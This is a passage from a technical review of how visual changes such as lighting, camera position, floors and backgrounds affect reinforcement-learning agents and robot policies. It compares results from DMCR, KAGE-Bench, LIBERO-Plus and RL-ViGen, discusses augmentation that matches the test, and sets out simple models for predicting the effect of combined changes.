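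A correction for the small sample raises this to about 10 runs. Halving the tolerated loss would raise it to about 34.

The tester should also look at each run separately, because an average can hide a rare but severe failure. If a method produces a hypersensitive agent in one run out of ten, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten runs will include none. If it produces one in every four runs on average, the chance is still about 6 per cent.

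Finally, the tester decides what to do after a failure. The easiest check is to repeat the test with new starting positions and run an exact null alongside it. If the agent also loses points on the exact null, the fault is in the test code. If it doesn't, the tester can confirm that the altered images still contain what the agent needs, either by training a new agent on them or by translating them back, as Gamrian and Goldberg did. The tester can then increase the change gradually from zero, as Stone and colleagues did with their background videos, to measure how much the agent can tolerate.

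A confirmed failure also affects how to interpret the agent's other results. Suppose an agent's performance collapses when its reflection fades slightly, and also when the floor changes from a checkerboard to grass. The first result suggests that the agent might fail under almost any change, so the second is only weak evidence that it had been using the checkerboard as a cue. An agent that passes the screen can go on to tests with larger changes, where a drop in performance is easier to trace to the factor that changed.

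## What tests of one factor at a time have found

No ranking of visual changes by how much they hurt performance holds across all the tests so far. For simulated robots trained from scratch in 2020 and 2021, new floors and backgrounds lowered performance the most. In KAGE-Bench's platform game, image filters and lighting effects lowered success the most. Recent robot policies, most of which learn by imitating demonstrations rather than by trial and error, usually cope with new lighting but often fail when the camera moves. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how far the tests change each factor, how they score the agents and what the agents saw in training.

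### Floors and backgrounds in DMCR

Grigsby and Qi trained agents on the default appearance of six tasks, then tested them on 100 new appearances, changing one factor at a time. On Walker, the SAC+AUG agent scored 919 with no change, 830 with new lighting, 551 with a new body colour, 518 with a moved camera, 106 with a new background and 31 with a new floor. A new floor alone was enough to stop the agent walking, and changing every factor at once lowered the score only slightly further, to 28.

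This table gives SAC+AUG's loss on each task, as a percentage of its unchanged score:

| Task | Lighting | Camera | Body colour | Floor | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup | 2 | 7 | 72 | 84 | 87 |
| Walker | 10 | 44 | 40 | 97 | 88 |
| Finger | 5 | 52 | 43 | 49 | 89 |
| Cheetah | 55 | 64 | 34 | 82 | 56 |
| Cartpole | 2 | 11 | 34 | 43 | 57 |
| Hopper | 13 | 78 | 54 | 95 | 96 |
| Average | 14 | 42 | 46 | 75 | 79 |

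The effects differ widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. Moving the camera reduced scores by 7 per cent in Ball in Cup and 78 per cent in Hopper. The Cartpole figures understate the damage, because an agent can apparently score about 200 points without controlling the pole.

Grigsby and Qi conclude that all their methods adapt well to changes in lighting, which is fair for five of the six tasks. In the sixth, Cheetah, SAC+AUG lost more than half its score under new lighting, and the other three agents they tested there lost between 30 and 39 per cent. Cheetah is also the only task where the robot's reflection shows clearly on the floor, so moving a light may change more of the picture there, though nobody has tested this explanation.

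The effect of a visual change depends as much on the agent as on the task. When the camera was moved, SAC+AE lost 77 per cent of its Walker score and CURL lost 14 per cent. Grigsby and Qi point out that SAC+AE is the only method they tested that does not train on randomly cropped images, and a crop shifts the picture much as a small camera movement does. Cropping can't fully explain the difference, because SAC+AUG also uses it and lost 44 per cent.

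They also mapped which parts of the image most strongly activated SAC+AUG's network in Ball in Cup. With the familiar floor, the network responded mainly to the ball's path and the nearest edge of the cup, which are the parts of the image that matter for the task. When the floor changed to concrete, the response spread to the floor. Maps like these are weak evidence on their own, but they suggest that the agent had not been using the old floor as a cue. It may never have learned to ignore a different floor, like the Breakout agent that failed when a rectangle appeared.

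### How much change halves the score

DMCR uses one fixed range for each factor. Stone and colleagues instead tested agents that had trained on six tasks without distractions, and gradually increased the strength of each change. The best methods lost half their score at a camera setting of 0.2 or a colour setting of 0.6.

A camera setting of 0.2 allows turns of up to 18 degrees and distances from 0.9 to 1.3 times the original. The program draws each value uniformly from its range, so most test episodes use smaller changes. The same agents tolerated quite drastic recolouring but lost half their score with a faint background video.

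The results roughly agree with DMCR's. SAC+AUG lost between 34 and 72 per cent when the robot's body could take any colour, and new backgrounds were the most harmful change on average. Both benchmarks use the same family of tasks and similar training methods, so their agreement is only weak evidence about other kinds of agent.

### The spread within KAGE-Bench's groups

Cherepanov and colleagues rank their six groups of changes by the share of success that agents lost. The ranking looks different when the measure is distance travelled:

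| Group | Pairs | Success lost (%) | Range across pairs (%) | Distance lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 9 | 86.8 | 34.3 to 98.8 | 11.7 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 80.5 | 71.4 to 95.5 | 20.8 |
| Layout (platform colour) | 1 | 62.8 | one pair only | 4.0 |
| Background | 10 | 53.3 | −1.3 to 99.0 | 30.5 |
| Distractors | 6 | 30.9 | 0.0 to 92.0 | 4.0 |
| Agent appearance | 5 | 21.1 | 8.3 to 31.3 | 2.4 |

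Background changes rank fourth by how much they reduce success but first by how much they reduce distance. Agents usually ran most of the level under a filter without finishing it, while many made little progress under a new background. The top three groups by distance keep the same order when ranked by lost return, with background changes reducing average return by about 818 points, lighting effects by 501 and filters by 448.

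The background group's average loss of 53.3 per cent is far from the loss in any of its ten pairs. In five pairs, agents trained on plain black backgrounds and lost between 92 and 99 per cent of their success. In the other five, agents trained on several flat colours or on photographs, and none lost more than 19 per cent. A benchmark with only the black-background pairs would show an average loss of 96 per cent and rank background as the most harmful group, while one with only the other five would show an average loss of 7 per cent and rank it as the least harmful.

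Two of the pairs are directly comparable because both test agents on purple, lime and indigo backgrounds. Agents trained on black lost 98.9 per cent of their success, while those trained on red, green and blue lost 18.8 per cent. Neither group had trained on any of the test colours.

Training with a single photograph as the background gave a similar benefit. When agents trained on one photograph were tested on another, their performance fell only from 0.94 to 0.85. This is probably because the photograph scrolls as the character runs, so the agent sees the character and platforms against many colours, whereas a black background never varies.

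The "filters" and "layout" groups also partly overlap, because both include the same kind of colour change at different strengths. The most damaging filter shifts every hue by 180 degrees, which turns cyan into red. If those agents trained with the game's default cyan platforms, the filter made almost the same change as the layout pair that replaces cyan platforms with red ones, but it also recoloured the character. Success fell from 0.86 to 0.32 with the layout pair and to 0.01 with the filter. Another pair changed only the character, from teal to pink, and success fell from 0.99 to 0.85.

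### Seven factors in LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues tested ten vision-language-action models on simulated tasks such as picking up a named object and putting it on a plate. One of them, RIPT-VLA, adds a stage of reinforcement learning. On every factor, it scored within about two points of OpenVLA-OFT, which they also tested.

Their benchmark changes seven factors, and only four of them are purely visual:

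- **Camera:** the scene camera moves up to twice as far away, swings around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, or tilts by 2 to 10 degrees.
- **Lighting:** the light's colour or direction, the highlights or the shadows change.
- **Background:** the walls or the work surface get new textures.
- **Noise:** the image is blurred or otherwise degraded.
- **Layout:** extra objects appear, or the target object starts in a different place.
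- **Robot:** the arm starts with its joints at different angles.
- **Language:** the written instruction has new wording.

A new starting angle changes the latent state but not the renderer, so a policy that fails from that angle may process the image correctly but have had too little training in moving from that position. The layout factor mixes the two kinds of change. When Fei and colleagues separated them, adding objects barely affected five of the models, but moving the target sharply lowered success. They conclude that the models had partly memorised where objects would be.

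Wang and colleagues later ran six newer policies on the same 10,030 task variants, three times each. They describe the robot factor as a change in the robot's "appearance or embodiment". But they used the LIBERO-Plus tasks, so their robot score almost certainly measures how well policies handle a change in the robot's starting pose, and it is not evidence that policies fail when a robot is repainted.

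The next table shows the percentage of successful trials in both studies. The 2025 figures come from the finished benchmark, so they differ by a few points from the earlier trial results for the same models.

| Factor | Ten models, 2025: average | Lowest to highest | Six models, 2026: average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 26.1 | 0.1 to 65.1 | 58.3 | 40.2 to 72.7 |
| Robot starting pose | 26.6 | 3.5 to 46.2 | 60.4 | 38.4 to 75.1 |
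| Noise | 49.1 | 10.9 to 79.0 | 82.5 | 67.2 to 90.2 |
| Layout | 58.5 | 28.5 to 74.2 | 80.0 | 74.9 to 86.5 |
| Language | 62.8 | 23.0 to 81.0 | 84.3 | 67.0 to 91.1 |
| Lighting | 67.1 | 8.1 to 92.7 | 95.4 | 93.7 to 98.5 |
| Background | 71.6 | 17.1 to 93.6 | 87.8 | 66.6 to 95.8 |

Average success was higher in 2026 for every factor, but it was still lowest for camera and starting pose. Each of the six newer policies had its lowest score on one of these two factors. The two studies tested different models, so the table doesn't show what caused the improvement.

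The averages again hide individual weaknesses. FastWAM, a policy built on a model that predicts video, succeeded in 94.2 per cent of trials with new lighting but only 66.6 per cent with new backgrounds. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 93.7 per cent with new backgrounds but only 38.4 per cent from new starting poses. In unaltered scenes, the two policies' success rates differed by little more than one percentage point.

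New lighting also sharply reduced the score of one robot policy, OpenVLA, from 76.5 per cent to 8.1 per cent. Fei and colleagues attribute the better results of other models to the wrist camera, whose close view changes less with the light. The camera is probably only part of the reason, because in their tests under new lighting OpenVLA-OFT scored 88.7 per cent with a wrist camera and 76.8 per cent without one, still far above OpenVLA.

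### A policy that ignores lighting and fails when the camera moves

The sharpest contrast between two factors comes from w²VLA, a policy that Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) present in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. It is designed to separate where the target object is from what to do with it. A heatmap laid over the image marks the object's location, and the policy combines this with the name of a skill, such as "pick up".

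They trained one w²VLA policy on all 40 tasks in LIBERO, the benchmark that LIBERO-Plus extends, and tested it without further training:

| Change | Success (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | |
| Noise | 88.1 | 0.5 |
| Background | 87.5 | 1.1 |
| Lighting | 87.0 | 1.6 |
| Layout | 67.3 | 21.3 |
| Robot starting pose | 59.9 | 28.7 |
| Camera | 9.8 | 78.8 |

Rewording the instruction cost nothing, because a separate planner turns every wording into the same short command before the policy receives it.

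The heatmap marks a position in the image, so the policy learns which arm movement goes with each position. Tsagkas and colleagues explain that this relationship holds only for the training camera. The cart-balancing agent with the sliding camera failed for the same reason.

The policy's small losses are partly due to help from the simulator. Some LIBERO objects do not look like their names (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box), so the vision model could not find them, and Tsagkas and colleagues took object locations from the simulator instead. New lighting, backgrounds or noise could not affect those locations.

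After the camera moved, the simulator still marked the right object in the image, so failure to find the target can't explain the collapse in performance. The policy apparently located the object in the image but reached for the wrong place. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest marking the object's position in three-dimensional space instead, using depth readings and the camera's known position, but they did not test this.

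They also report another group's published scores for π0.5, a larger policy. It succeeded in 72.0 per cent of trials with a moved camera, 76.6 per cent from new starting poses and 96.1 per cent under new lighting. Wang and colleagues measured 70.6, 75.1 and 96.8 per cent for the same policy. Results for one model on one benchmark can therefore be quite repeatable, even though rankings vary between benchmarks.

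### Why lighting is mild in DMCR and severe in KAGE-Bench

New lighting reduced SAC+AUG's performance by an average of 14 per cent in DMCR, while KAGE-Bench's lighting effects reduced its agents' success by 80.5 per cent. Part of the difference is that the two benchmarks change lighting in different ways. DMCR moves and softens the light in a three-dimensional scene, within limits that Grigsby and Qi chose to keep the robot visible. KAGE-Env adds point lights to a flat scene that had none in training. Cherepanov and colleagues also deliberately included some severe failures in KAGE-Bench.

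Scoring explains another part of the difference between the benchmarks. KAGE-Bench's success rate counts only near-perfect runs, whereas DMCR's return gives a robot credit for walking fairly well. KAGE-Bench's lighting effects reduce the distance an agent travels by 20.8 per cent, which is much closer to DMCR's 14 per cent loss. Under new lighting, SAC+AUG kept 90 per cent of its Walker score on average, but many of those episodes would probably have failed under a pass mark as strict as KAGE-Bench's.

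**Training variety** may also matter. In a three-dimensional simulator, shading on a limb can change as the limb moves, so DMCR's agents may have seen some variation in brightness during training. An agent in a flat game with a black background sees almost none. The background pairs show how much a little variety can help with new backgrounds, but not whether it also helps with new lights. Training KAGE-Env agents on photographs and then testing them with four lights could settle this.

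### Why camera shifts dominate for pretrained robot policies

In DMCR, moving the camera hurt performance less on average than changing the floor or background, but for the 2026 robot policies it hurt performance by far the most of any visual change. There are at least four possible explanations, some better supported than others.

The simplest explanation for the different results is that the studies moved the camera by different amounts. Grigsby and Qi's benchmark, DMCR, allowed only minor shifts and tilts, whereas LIBERO-Plus can swing the camera by tens of degrees or double its distance. Stone and colleagues found that agents trained from scratch lost half their score within an 18-degree range. If DMCR's cameras had moved as far as those in LIBERO-Plus, its agents' scores would probably have fallen much more.

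Pretraining could explain why backgrounds and lighting have become less harmful, because vision-language models learn from large collections of images that show the same kind of object in many settings. But pretraining is not sufficient, since OpenVLA starts from a pretrained vision-language model and still had a success rate of only 34.8 per cent with new backgrounds. It is also not necessary, since KAGE-Bench's agents were trained from scratch, and those trained on a few photographs succeeded almost as often with a new one.

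Tsagkas and colleagues' results for two policies are also evidence against pretraining as the main explanation for camera failures. Both w²VLA and a version of an older policy, OTTER, use the same frozen vision-language model, but w²VLA lost 78.8 points and OTTER lost 28.1 when the camera was moved. How the policies used the visual information must have mattered a great deal, although w²VLA also uses a second vision model.

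**Geometry** explains why a policy can recognise every object and still miss. A new camera angle, unlike new lighting, requires a different rule for turning image positions into movements. The w²VLA result is the best evidence for this because the test removed the difficulty of finding the object. But it covers only one policy, whose design ties it unusually closely to image positions.

Training variety is the explanation with the most direct experimental support. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations from varied scenes. Its success with moved cameras rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, so most of the earlier failures came from a lack of suitable training rather than missing information. Success with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent, although the two factors had looked similar in the rankings.

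The geometric explanation is compatible with the one based on training variety, because the geometry makes a new rule necessary and varied camera positions give the policy a chance to learn it. Fei and colleagues also credit varied training data for the general robustness of two related models, π0 and π0-fast. Varied data can't fully explain the camera results, since π0 scored 13.8 per cent with moved cameras and π0-fast scored 65.1 per cent.

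### Why factors have no common unit of size

Saying that camera changes are worse than lighting changes implies that the two changes were equally large. This can't be checked, because degrees can't be converted into brightness levels.

Putting visual factors on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable. Stone and colleagues' best agents lost half their score at 0.2 for the camera and 0.6 for colour, which makes the camera look three times as harmful. But 0.2 means 18 degrees only because the camera scale ends at 90. If the designers had ended it at 30 degrees and shortened the range of distances to match, the same results would have put the loss of half the score at 0.6, as for colour.

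A ranking can also reverse when the ranges change. All the methods scored lower as the changes grew, so the two halfway points are enough to predict what would happen in these tests:

| Test | Camera setting | Colour setting | More harmful factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 (under half lost) | 0.8 (over half lost) | Colour |
| B | 0.4 (over half lost) | 0.3 (under half lost) | Camera |

Both tests use the same agents and reasonable-looking settings, yet they support opposite headlines.

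Measuring every change by its effect on the pixels doesn't work for cameras, because a larger camera movement can change the pixels less. On a black-and-white checkerboard floor with squares 8 pixels wide, a camera movement that shifts the floor sideways by 1 pixel flips one pixel in eight between 0 and 255, so the average change is about 32 levels. A shift of 8 pixels flips every pixel, for an average change of 255. A shift of 16 pixels, the largest of the three, brings the pattern back to where it started, so the average change is 0. Pixel differences also predict harm poorly, as the faint background videos showed.

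Another option is to define the size of a change by how often agents fail. Fei and colleagues sort their tasks into five difficulty levels by the success of four reference models. This helps compare a new model with those four, but it can't show which factor is more harmful. Two changes at the same level are equally difficult by definition, and a different set of reference models could put them at different levels.

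A developer testing an agent for a particular robot can vary each factor over the range expected in use. For example, a factory robot's camera might get knocked by up to 3 degrees over several months, while the light ranges from full daylight to a single lamp. Testing over those two ranges shows which factor reduces that robot's performance more. The result could differ for a robot with its camera on a moving vehicle and constant lighting.

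Comparing two agents on the same factor avoids the difficulty of converting degrees into brightness levels, because both agents face the same changes. On LIBERO-Plus's camera tests, π0.5 succeeded in 70.6 per cent of trials and FastWAM in 44.7 per cent, so π0.5 copes better with those camera positions. It could still do worse than FastWAM over some other range, for example if one policy tolerates small tilts and the other tolerates large changes of distance.

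## Whether a small loss shows real invariance or matched training

Two agents can face the same visual change in a test without being equally prepared for it. Many training methods use data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, and some of these alterations resemble the changes in the test. A random crop resembles a small camera movement, and colour jitter changes the colours of the robot and the floor. If an agent trained this way loses little performance when the floor changes, it may have learned to ignore scenery in general, or only the kind of change it saw in training.

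### Colour filters and the floor in Ball in Cup

The clearest case comes from DMCR. Grigsby and Qi trained an agent, SAC+AUG, on randomly cropped images. In Ball in Cup, it scored 934.5 with the default floor and 147.1 with new floors, a loss of 84 per cent. They trained a second version, SAC+NR+AUG, on images that had also passed through a network layer with random weights, which works like a random colour filter. It scored 948.5 and 932.6, a loss of 1.7 per cent. A version with colour jitter, SAC+CJ+AUG, did equally well, scoring 955.6 and 949.3.

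Under both methods, the agents trained only on altered versions of the default checkerboard and never saw grass, ice or concrete, so some of what they learned did transfer to unfamiliar floors.

Colour jitter is the better one to examine further, because Grigsby and Qi tested it on all six of their tasks. The table gives the average loss for each factor, as a percentage of the unchanged score:

| Factor | Crops only | Crops and colour jitter |
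|---|---|---|
| Body colour | 46 | 9 |
| Floor | 75 | 34 |
| Background | 79 | 63 |
| Lighting | 14 | 9 |
| Camera | 42 | 43 |

Jitter removed about four-fifths of the loss from changing body colour, the change it imitates most closely, and just over half of the loss from changing the floor. It did not reduce the loss from changing the camera, which recolouring cannot imitate.

The average for floors combines very different results across tasks. With jitter, the loss was under 1 per cent in Ball in Cup, Finger and Cartpole, but 42 per cent in Walker, 78 per cent in Cheetah and 83 per cent in Hopper. In the last three tasks the robot stands or runs on the floor. Jitter changes the colours of the checkerboard but not its pattern, so these agents may still have relied on the edges of the squares around the robot's feet, though Grigsby and Qi did not test this. They report random-filter results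 only for Ball in Cup, Finger and Cartpole, so the 1.7 per cent figure comes from a task in which jitter had already kept the loss under 1 per cent.

### A three-pixel agent

A small extension of the two-pixel example shows how an agent can be truly invariant to one factor and helpless against another. Let the agent see three pixels: a plain pixel showing s, a decorative pixel showing αs and another decorative pixel showing βs. Its output is

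a = w₁s + w₂αs + w₃βs

and the right action is still −s. During training, augmentation sets α to 1 or −1 at random, while β is always 1. The average cost is then

½[(1 + w₁ + w₃)² + w₂²]

Gradient descent from zero leaves w₂ at 0, because any other value raises the cost, and takes w₁ and w₃ to −0.5 each.

| Test | Output | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| α = −1, β = 1 | −s | 0 |
| α = 10, β = 1 | −s | 0 |
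| α = 1, β = −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent ignores the first decoration completely, even at α = 10, which is far outside its training range, so memorisation doesn't explain its perfect score. But the second decoration, which augmentation never varied, still determines half of the agent's behaviour, and flipping it lowers the score to that of an agent that stands still.

Whether matched training invalidates the test depends on what the tester wants to know. A developer whose robot will work on many different floors should train it on many floors, or on convincing imitations of them, and a small loss in the floor test is then the result the developer needs. Grigsby and Qi recommend strong colour changes for this reason, but note that these changes sometimes lower the score in the training environment. In Finger, the default-look score fell from 916.7 with crops alone to 798.5 with jitter.

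Researchers also use visual tests to predict how agents will cope with changes nobody has thought of. Once the training method imitates the tested factor, the test result is no longer good evidence for that prediction. Real networks are less neatly divided than the three-pixel agent, so the modest gain on backgrounds in DMCR may reflect some wider benefit. It may also come from overlap, since jitter recolours the sky along with everything else.

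### Methods that fit their benchmark

The same problem can affect a whole field when many groups develop methods on one benchmark. In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) warn that the habit of demonstrating new algorithms on a few established benchmarks risks "promoting overfitting to these benchmarks". This can happen even if no agent trains on the test images, because researchers try several augmentations and publish the one that scores best, and the next group starts from there.

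Yuan and colleagues built a wider benchmark that covers walking robots, table-top manipulation, driving, indoor navigation and a robot hand. They trained eight existing algorithms in fixed scenes and tested them in changed ones. No algorithm was best everywhere, and some that had looked advanced on older benchmarks did worse here. The researchers conclude that the older results may have misrepresented progress.

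Yuan and colleagues often explain a method's success by a match between its training and the test. In the driving tests, rain and darkness change how much fine detail the image contains, and the best method was SRM, which randomly removes some coarse or fine detail from its training images. PIE-G, which starts from a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, did best in indoor navigation, where the images look most like photographs, but it struggled on dark roads. When the camera moved slightly in the robot-hand tasks, most methods coped to some degree, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to training on randomly shifted images. Nearly all methods failed after large camera changes. The exception was SGQN, which trains its network to focus on the pixels that matter most for its decisions.

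These explanations are plausible, but Yuan and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results and did not test them by, for instance, removing SRM's augmentation. A lower rank on new tasks also does not prove that a method overfitted to the old benchmark, because the new tasks require different skills as well. For example, a robot hand opening a door has to pick out finer details than a walker does.

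### What the encoder check adds

An agent's score does not show whether its network represents two floors the same way or represents them differently and the agent acts well anyway. To examine this directly, Grigsby and Qi rendered a single latent state with hundreds of different floors and passed each image through the agent's encoder, the part of the network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers. They calculated the standard deviation of each number across the floors. If the encoder ignored the floor completely, every standard deviation would be zero.

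In Ball in Cup, averaged over five trained agents, the numbers varied much less with random filters than with crops alone. The check gave very similar results for colour jitter in Cartpole. This is useful evidence that the improvement comes from how the network reads the image. Without it, a good floor score could also be explained by a policy that misreads the image but corrects its mistakes over the following steps.

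The check does not settle whether the invariance extends beyond matched training. Grigsby and Qi changed only the floor, so a steady encoder in their test is not evidence that it would stay steady with new backgrounds or cameras. Their training also slightly penalises the encoder whenever it gives different outputs for an original image and its altered copy, so training with random filters directly teaches the encoder to stay steady when colours change.

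A varying encoder is not always a problem either, because the policy may ignore the part that varies. Suppose the encoder produces two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the policy's action is 2z₁. The figures below are invented:

| Agent | Shift in z₁ on a new floor | Shift in z₂ | Shift in the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 5 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

Agent B's behaviour changes thirty times as much as agent A's, even though its encoder varies far less. The measured variation also depends partly on the scale of the encoder's outputs, which is arbitrary. If one network's encoder outputs are a tenth the size of another's and its policy multiplies them by ten, the two networks behave identically, but the first one's encoder appears ten times as steady.

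An encoder that gave the same output for every image would pass the test perfectly but be useless. A whole agent can have a similar problem. Yuan and colleagues found that DrQ, a method that trains on slightly shifted images, generalised better than expected in the driving tests. They suspect that its policy had collapsed and was choosing from the same distribution of actions whatever the image. Such an agent loses little performance when the weather changes because it hardly uses the image.

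A tester can guard against these errors by rendering many latent states, each with many floors, and dividing the spread of the encoder's outputs across floors by their spread across states. This ratio does not depend on the scale of the outputs, and if the spread across states is zero, the tester can see immediately that the encoder does not distinguish between states. The tester should make the same comparison for the agent's actions, because only the actions can affect the return.

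### Lyu and colleagues' bound

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) connect the encoder to the generalisation gap mathematically in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*. Let ϱ be the largest distance between the encoder's outputs for an original image and its altered version, over all states. Let L_π be the most the action can change for each unit of change in the encoder's output, and L_r the most the reward can change for each unit of change in the action. A shift of ϱ in the encoder's output then changes the action by at most L_πϱ, and the reward at that step by at most L_rL_πϱ. Adding up the steps from 0 to T, with discount factor γ, gives

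gap ≤ L_r L_π ϱ · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ)

This is the part of the bound that remains when the physics and starting positions stay the same. The full bound has further terms for changes in either and for training on a limited number of episodes.

With L_r = 0.5, L_π = 2 and ϱ = 0.01, the reward at any step can change by at most 0.01. For γ = 0.99 and a long episode, the last factor is about 100, so the gap is at most 1 point. If each step earns up to 1 point, the highest possible return is about 100, so the loss is at most 1 per cent of that. With ϱ = 1, the bound becomes 100 points, so it does not rule out losing the entire return.

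The result assumes that the physics, the policy, the encoder and the reward all respond smoothly. Lyu and colleagues admit that the argument fails if the physics can change abruptly, which nearly happens when a robot's foot hits the ground. They also acknowledge that many simulators, including the one used in their experiments, do not meet the mathematical conditions needed to apply their method directly.

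The proof has a more serious limitation. It compares the rewards for the original and altered actions along a single fixed sequence of states, whereas in a real test a wrong action also changes the next state. Suppose the reward for the cart on its rail depends only on the cart's position, not on the force applied. Then L_r is 0 and the formula gives a gap of 0, however large the encoder's errors are. But a cart that receives the wrong pushes will drift away from the middle and lose reward. A complete bound would have to account for how such errors build up. Lyu and colleagues do this for differences in starting position, where the distance between two runs may grow by a constant factor at every step. At 5 per cent per step, a small difference can become 131 times as large after 100 steps.

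The formula from Lyu and colleagues gives an upper limit, so a small ϱ keeps the loss small under the stated assumptions. But the loss can also be small when ϱ is large, as it is for agent A in the table above. The formula therefore does not imply their conclusion that the gap can be small only if the encoder's outputs stay close together.

Their experiments are informative even without the theorem. They recorded runs of trained agents, kept the states fixed, replaced the backgrounds with videos or changed the colours, and measured how far the encoder's output and the action moved. Among six methods, DrQ generally showed the largest shifts. SODA, SVEA and PIE-G, which usually generalise better, showed much smaller ones. That supports a link between steady actions and good scores, but the steadiness could come from either general invariance or matched training. SODA explicitly trains its encoder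 to give similar outputs for different versions of an image, and the version of SVEA they used trains on random filters much like those in SAC+NR+AUG.

### Coloured patches and extra background colours

KAGE-Bench offers a test in which the augmentation resembles the changes less closely. Cherepanov and colleagues covered random patches of the training images with solid colour, a method called cutout colour, and retested eight of their hardest pairs. Agents trained this way always mastered the training environment, and they did better than ordinary agents on seven of the eight changes. Success rates for six of the pairs were:

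| Change | Ordinary training | With coloured patches |
|---|---|---|
| Seven identical circles | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Four point lights | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Brighter image | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Bright light in the centre | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| All hues shifted by 180 degrees | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Red platforms instead of cyan | 0.32 | 0.04 |

In the other two pairs, which change a black background to noise or to purple, average return improved from −1,979 to −304 and from −1,489 to −261.

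The augmentation helps but leaves most of the problem unsolved, even though each figure uses the best checkpoint from every run. The largest gain in the table is for extra circles, which are themselves small patches of colour. The augmentation never shifts all the hues together, and it barely helped when the test shifted them that way. It made the agents worse when the platforms were red. Perhaps the agents had learned to treat any unfamiliar block of colour as clutter, including the ground they had to land on, but no experiment has checked this.

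Cropping did not help in this game. Cherepanov and colleagues found that agents trained on cropped and resized images almost never finished a level, and that CURL, DrQ and SVEA also succeeded only about 1 per cent of the time under the training visuals. The best evidence that cropping is responsible is the comparison between crops and coloured patches within one learning algorithm, since CURL, DrQ and SVEA also learn in a different way. The researchers attribute the failures to the loss of exact screen positions, as described earlier. This explanation fits resizing better than shifting, because resizing changes the apparent distance to a cliff, while a plain shift moves the character and the cliff together. Whatever the cause, an augmentation that prepares a walking robot for small camera movements can stop another agent learning its task.

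Changing the training environment itself worked much better. In the background pairs compared earlier, training on red, green and blue backgrounds instead of black cut the loss of success on purple, lime and indigo from 98.9 to 18.8 per cent.

The agents trained on three colours had already seen the kind of change used in the test, one flat colour replacing another. If the game defines its colours as web browsers do, lime is a brighter green, and purple and indigo are mixtures of red and blue. The result therefore shows transfer to nearby colours, and a test on noise or photographs would show whether it goes further. The agents trained on a single colour saw only black, so the two groups differed both in how many colours they saw and in whether they saw any colour besides black. Training on red alone would separate these two effects.

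### Reporting covered and uncovered changes separately

A tester can keep the two explanations apart with a few extra steps:

1. **List what training covered.** This includes every appearance in the training environment, every augmentation with its range, and any pretraining images. If a crop moves the picture by up to 4 pixels and the test camera moves it by 10, the augmentation covers only part of the test. For a model pretrained on images from the internet, the honest entry is often "unknown".
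2. **Hold out one kind of change entirely.** Reserving a few colours is not enough if the agent trains on other colours. To hold out colour, the tester removes colour jitter, random filters and coloured backgrounds from training, and does not use colour results to choose checkpoints or settings. If a developer sees the held-out score and adjusts the method to improve it, the next test needs a different held-out change.
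3. **Train with and without the matching augmentation.** The difference in loss shows how much of the agent's robustness depends on it. For floors in Ball in Cup, adding random filters reduced the loss from 84 to 1.7 per cent, so nearly all of it did.
4. **Report the two groups separately.** An average over covered and uncovered factors depends on how many of each the benchmark happens to contain.

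If only one factor is held out, the result may reflect that factor more than the method. A more thorough test would hold out each factor in turn. With four factors and five training runs for each, that takes 20 runs.

Grigsby and Qi's figures for SAC+NR+AUG in Ball in Cup show what such a report might look like:

| Factor | What training covered | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Body colour | New colours | 1.1 |
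| Floor | New colours, but no new materials | 1.7 |
| Lighting | Some changes in brightness and colour | 0.1 |
| Camera | Small shifts, but no tilts | 8.8 |
| Background | New colours, but no landscapes | 38.6 |

The average loss is 10 per cent. Someone planning to use this agent outdoors would do better to look at the last row.

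## Combined changes and what visual tests leave untested

A robot working outdoors can meet new light, ground and scenery on the same day. In Ball in Cup, the agent trained with random colour filters lost at most 39 per cent of its score when a single factor changed, but 57 per cent when every factor changed at once. Predicting the 57 per cent loss from single-factor tests would require a rule for combining the individual losses.

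### The multiplicative prediction

A simple rule assumes that each change removes a fixed share of whatever score the other changes have left. Let J₀ be the score with no changes and Jᵢ the score when only factor i changes. With n factors, the predicted score is

J₀ × (J₁/J₀) × (J₂/J₀) × ⋯ × (Jₙ/J₀)

Grigsby and Qi report the scores needed to try this on DMCR. For the agent with random filters, taking lighting, camera, body colour, floor and background in that order, the prediction is

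948.5 × 0.999 × 0.912 × 0.989 × 0.983 × 0.614 ≈ 516

The measured score was 411, so the changes together did more harm than the rule predicts. For the Walker agent trained with colour jitter, the rule predicts 62 and the measured score was 72, so the changes did slightly less harm than predicted.

The rule fails badly when an agent can score points without any skill. For SAC+AUG in Ball in Cup, it predicts about 5, but the agent scored 103. Agents that fail at this task still get about 100 points, so no combination of changes could have brought the score down to 5. The remedy is to subtract the no-skill score from every figure, multiply the ratios, and add it back at the end. The table does this for the agent with colour jitter, using rough no-skill scores taken from the worst results in each task (100 for Ball in Cup, 200 for Cartpole, 25 for Walker and 0 for the rest):

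| Task | Simple prediction | Corrected prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup | 457 | 463 | 322 |
| Finger | 127 | 127 | 83 |
| Cartpole | 333 | 372 | 359 |
| Walker | 62 | 78 | 72 |
| Cheetah | 18 | 18 | 47 |
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The correction reverses the result for Walker, where the measured score is now below the prediction. With five training runs and no error bars, differences of 6 or 10 points are too small to interpret. The larger differences are inconsistent across tasks, since the combined changes did clearly more harm than predicted in Ball in Cup and Finger but less in Cheetah. Single-factor losses therefore give a rough estimate of the combined score in DMCR, but the error can be a third of the prediction or more.

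### Agents trained with all the distractions at once

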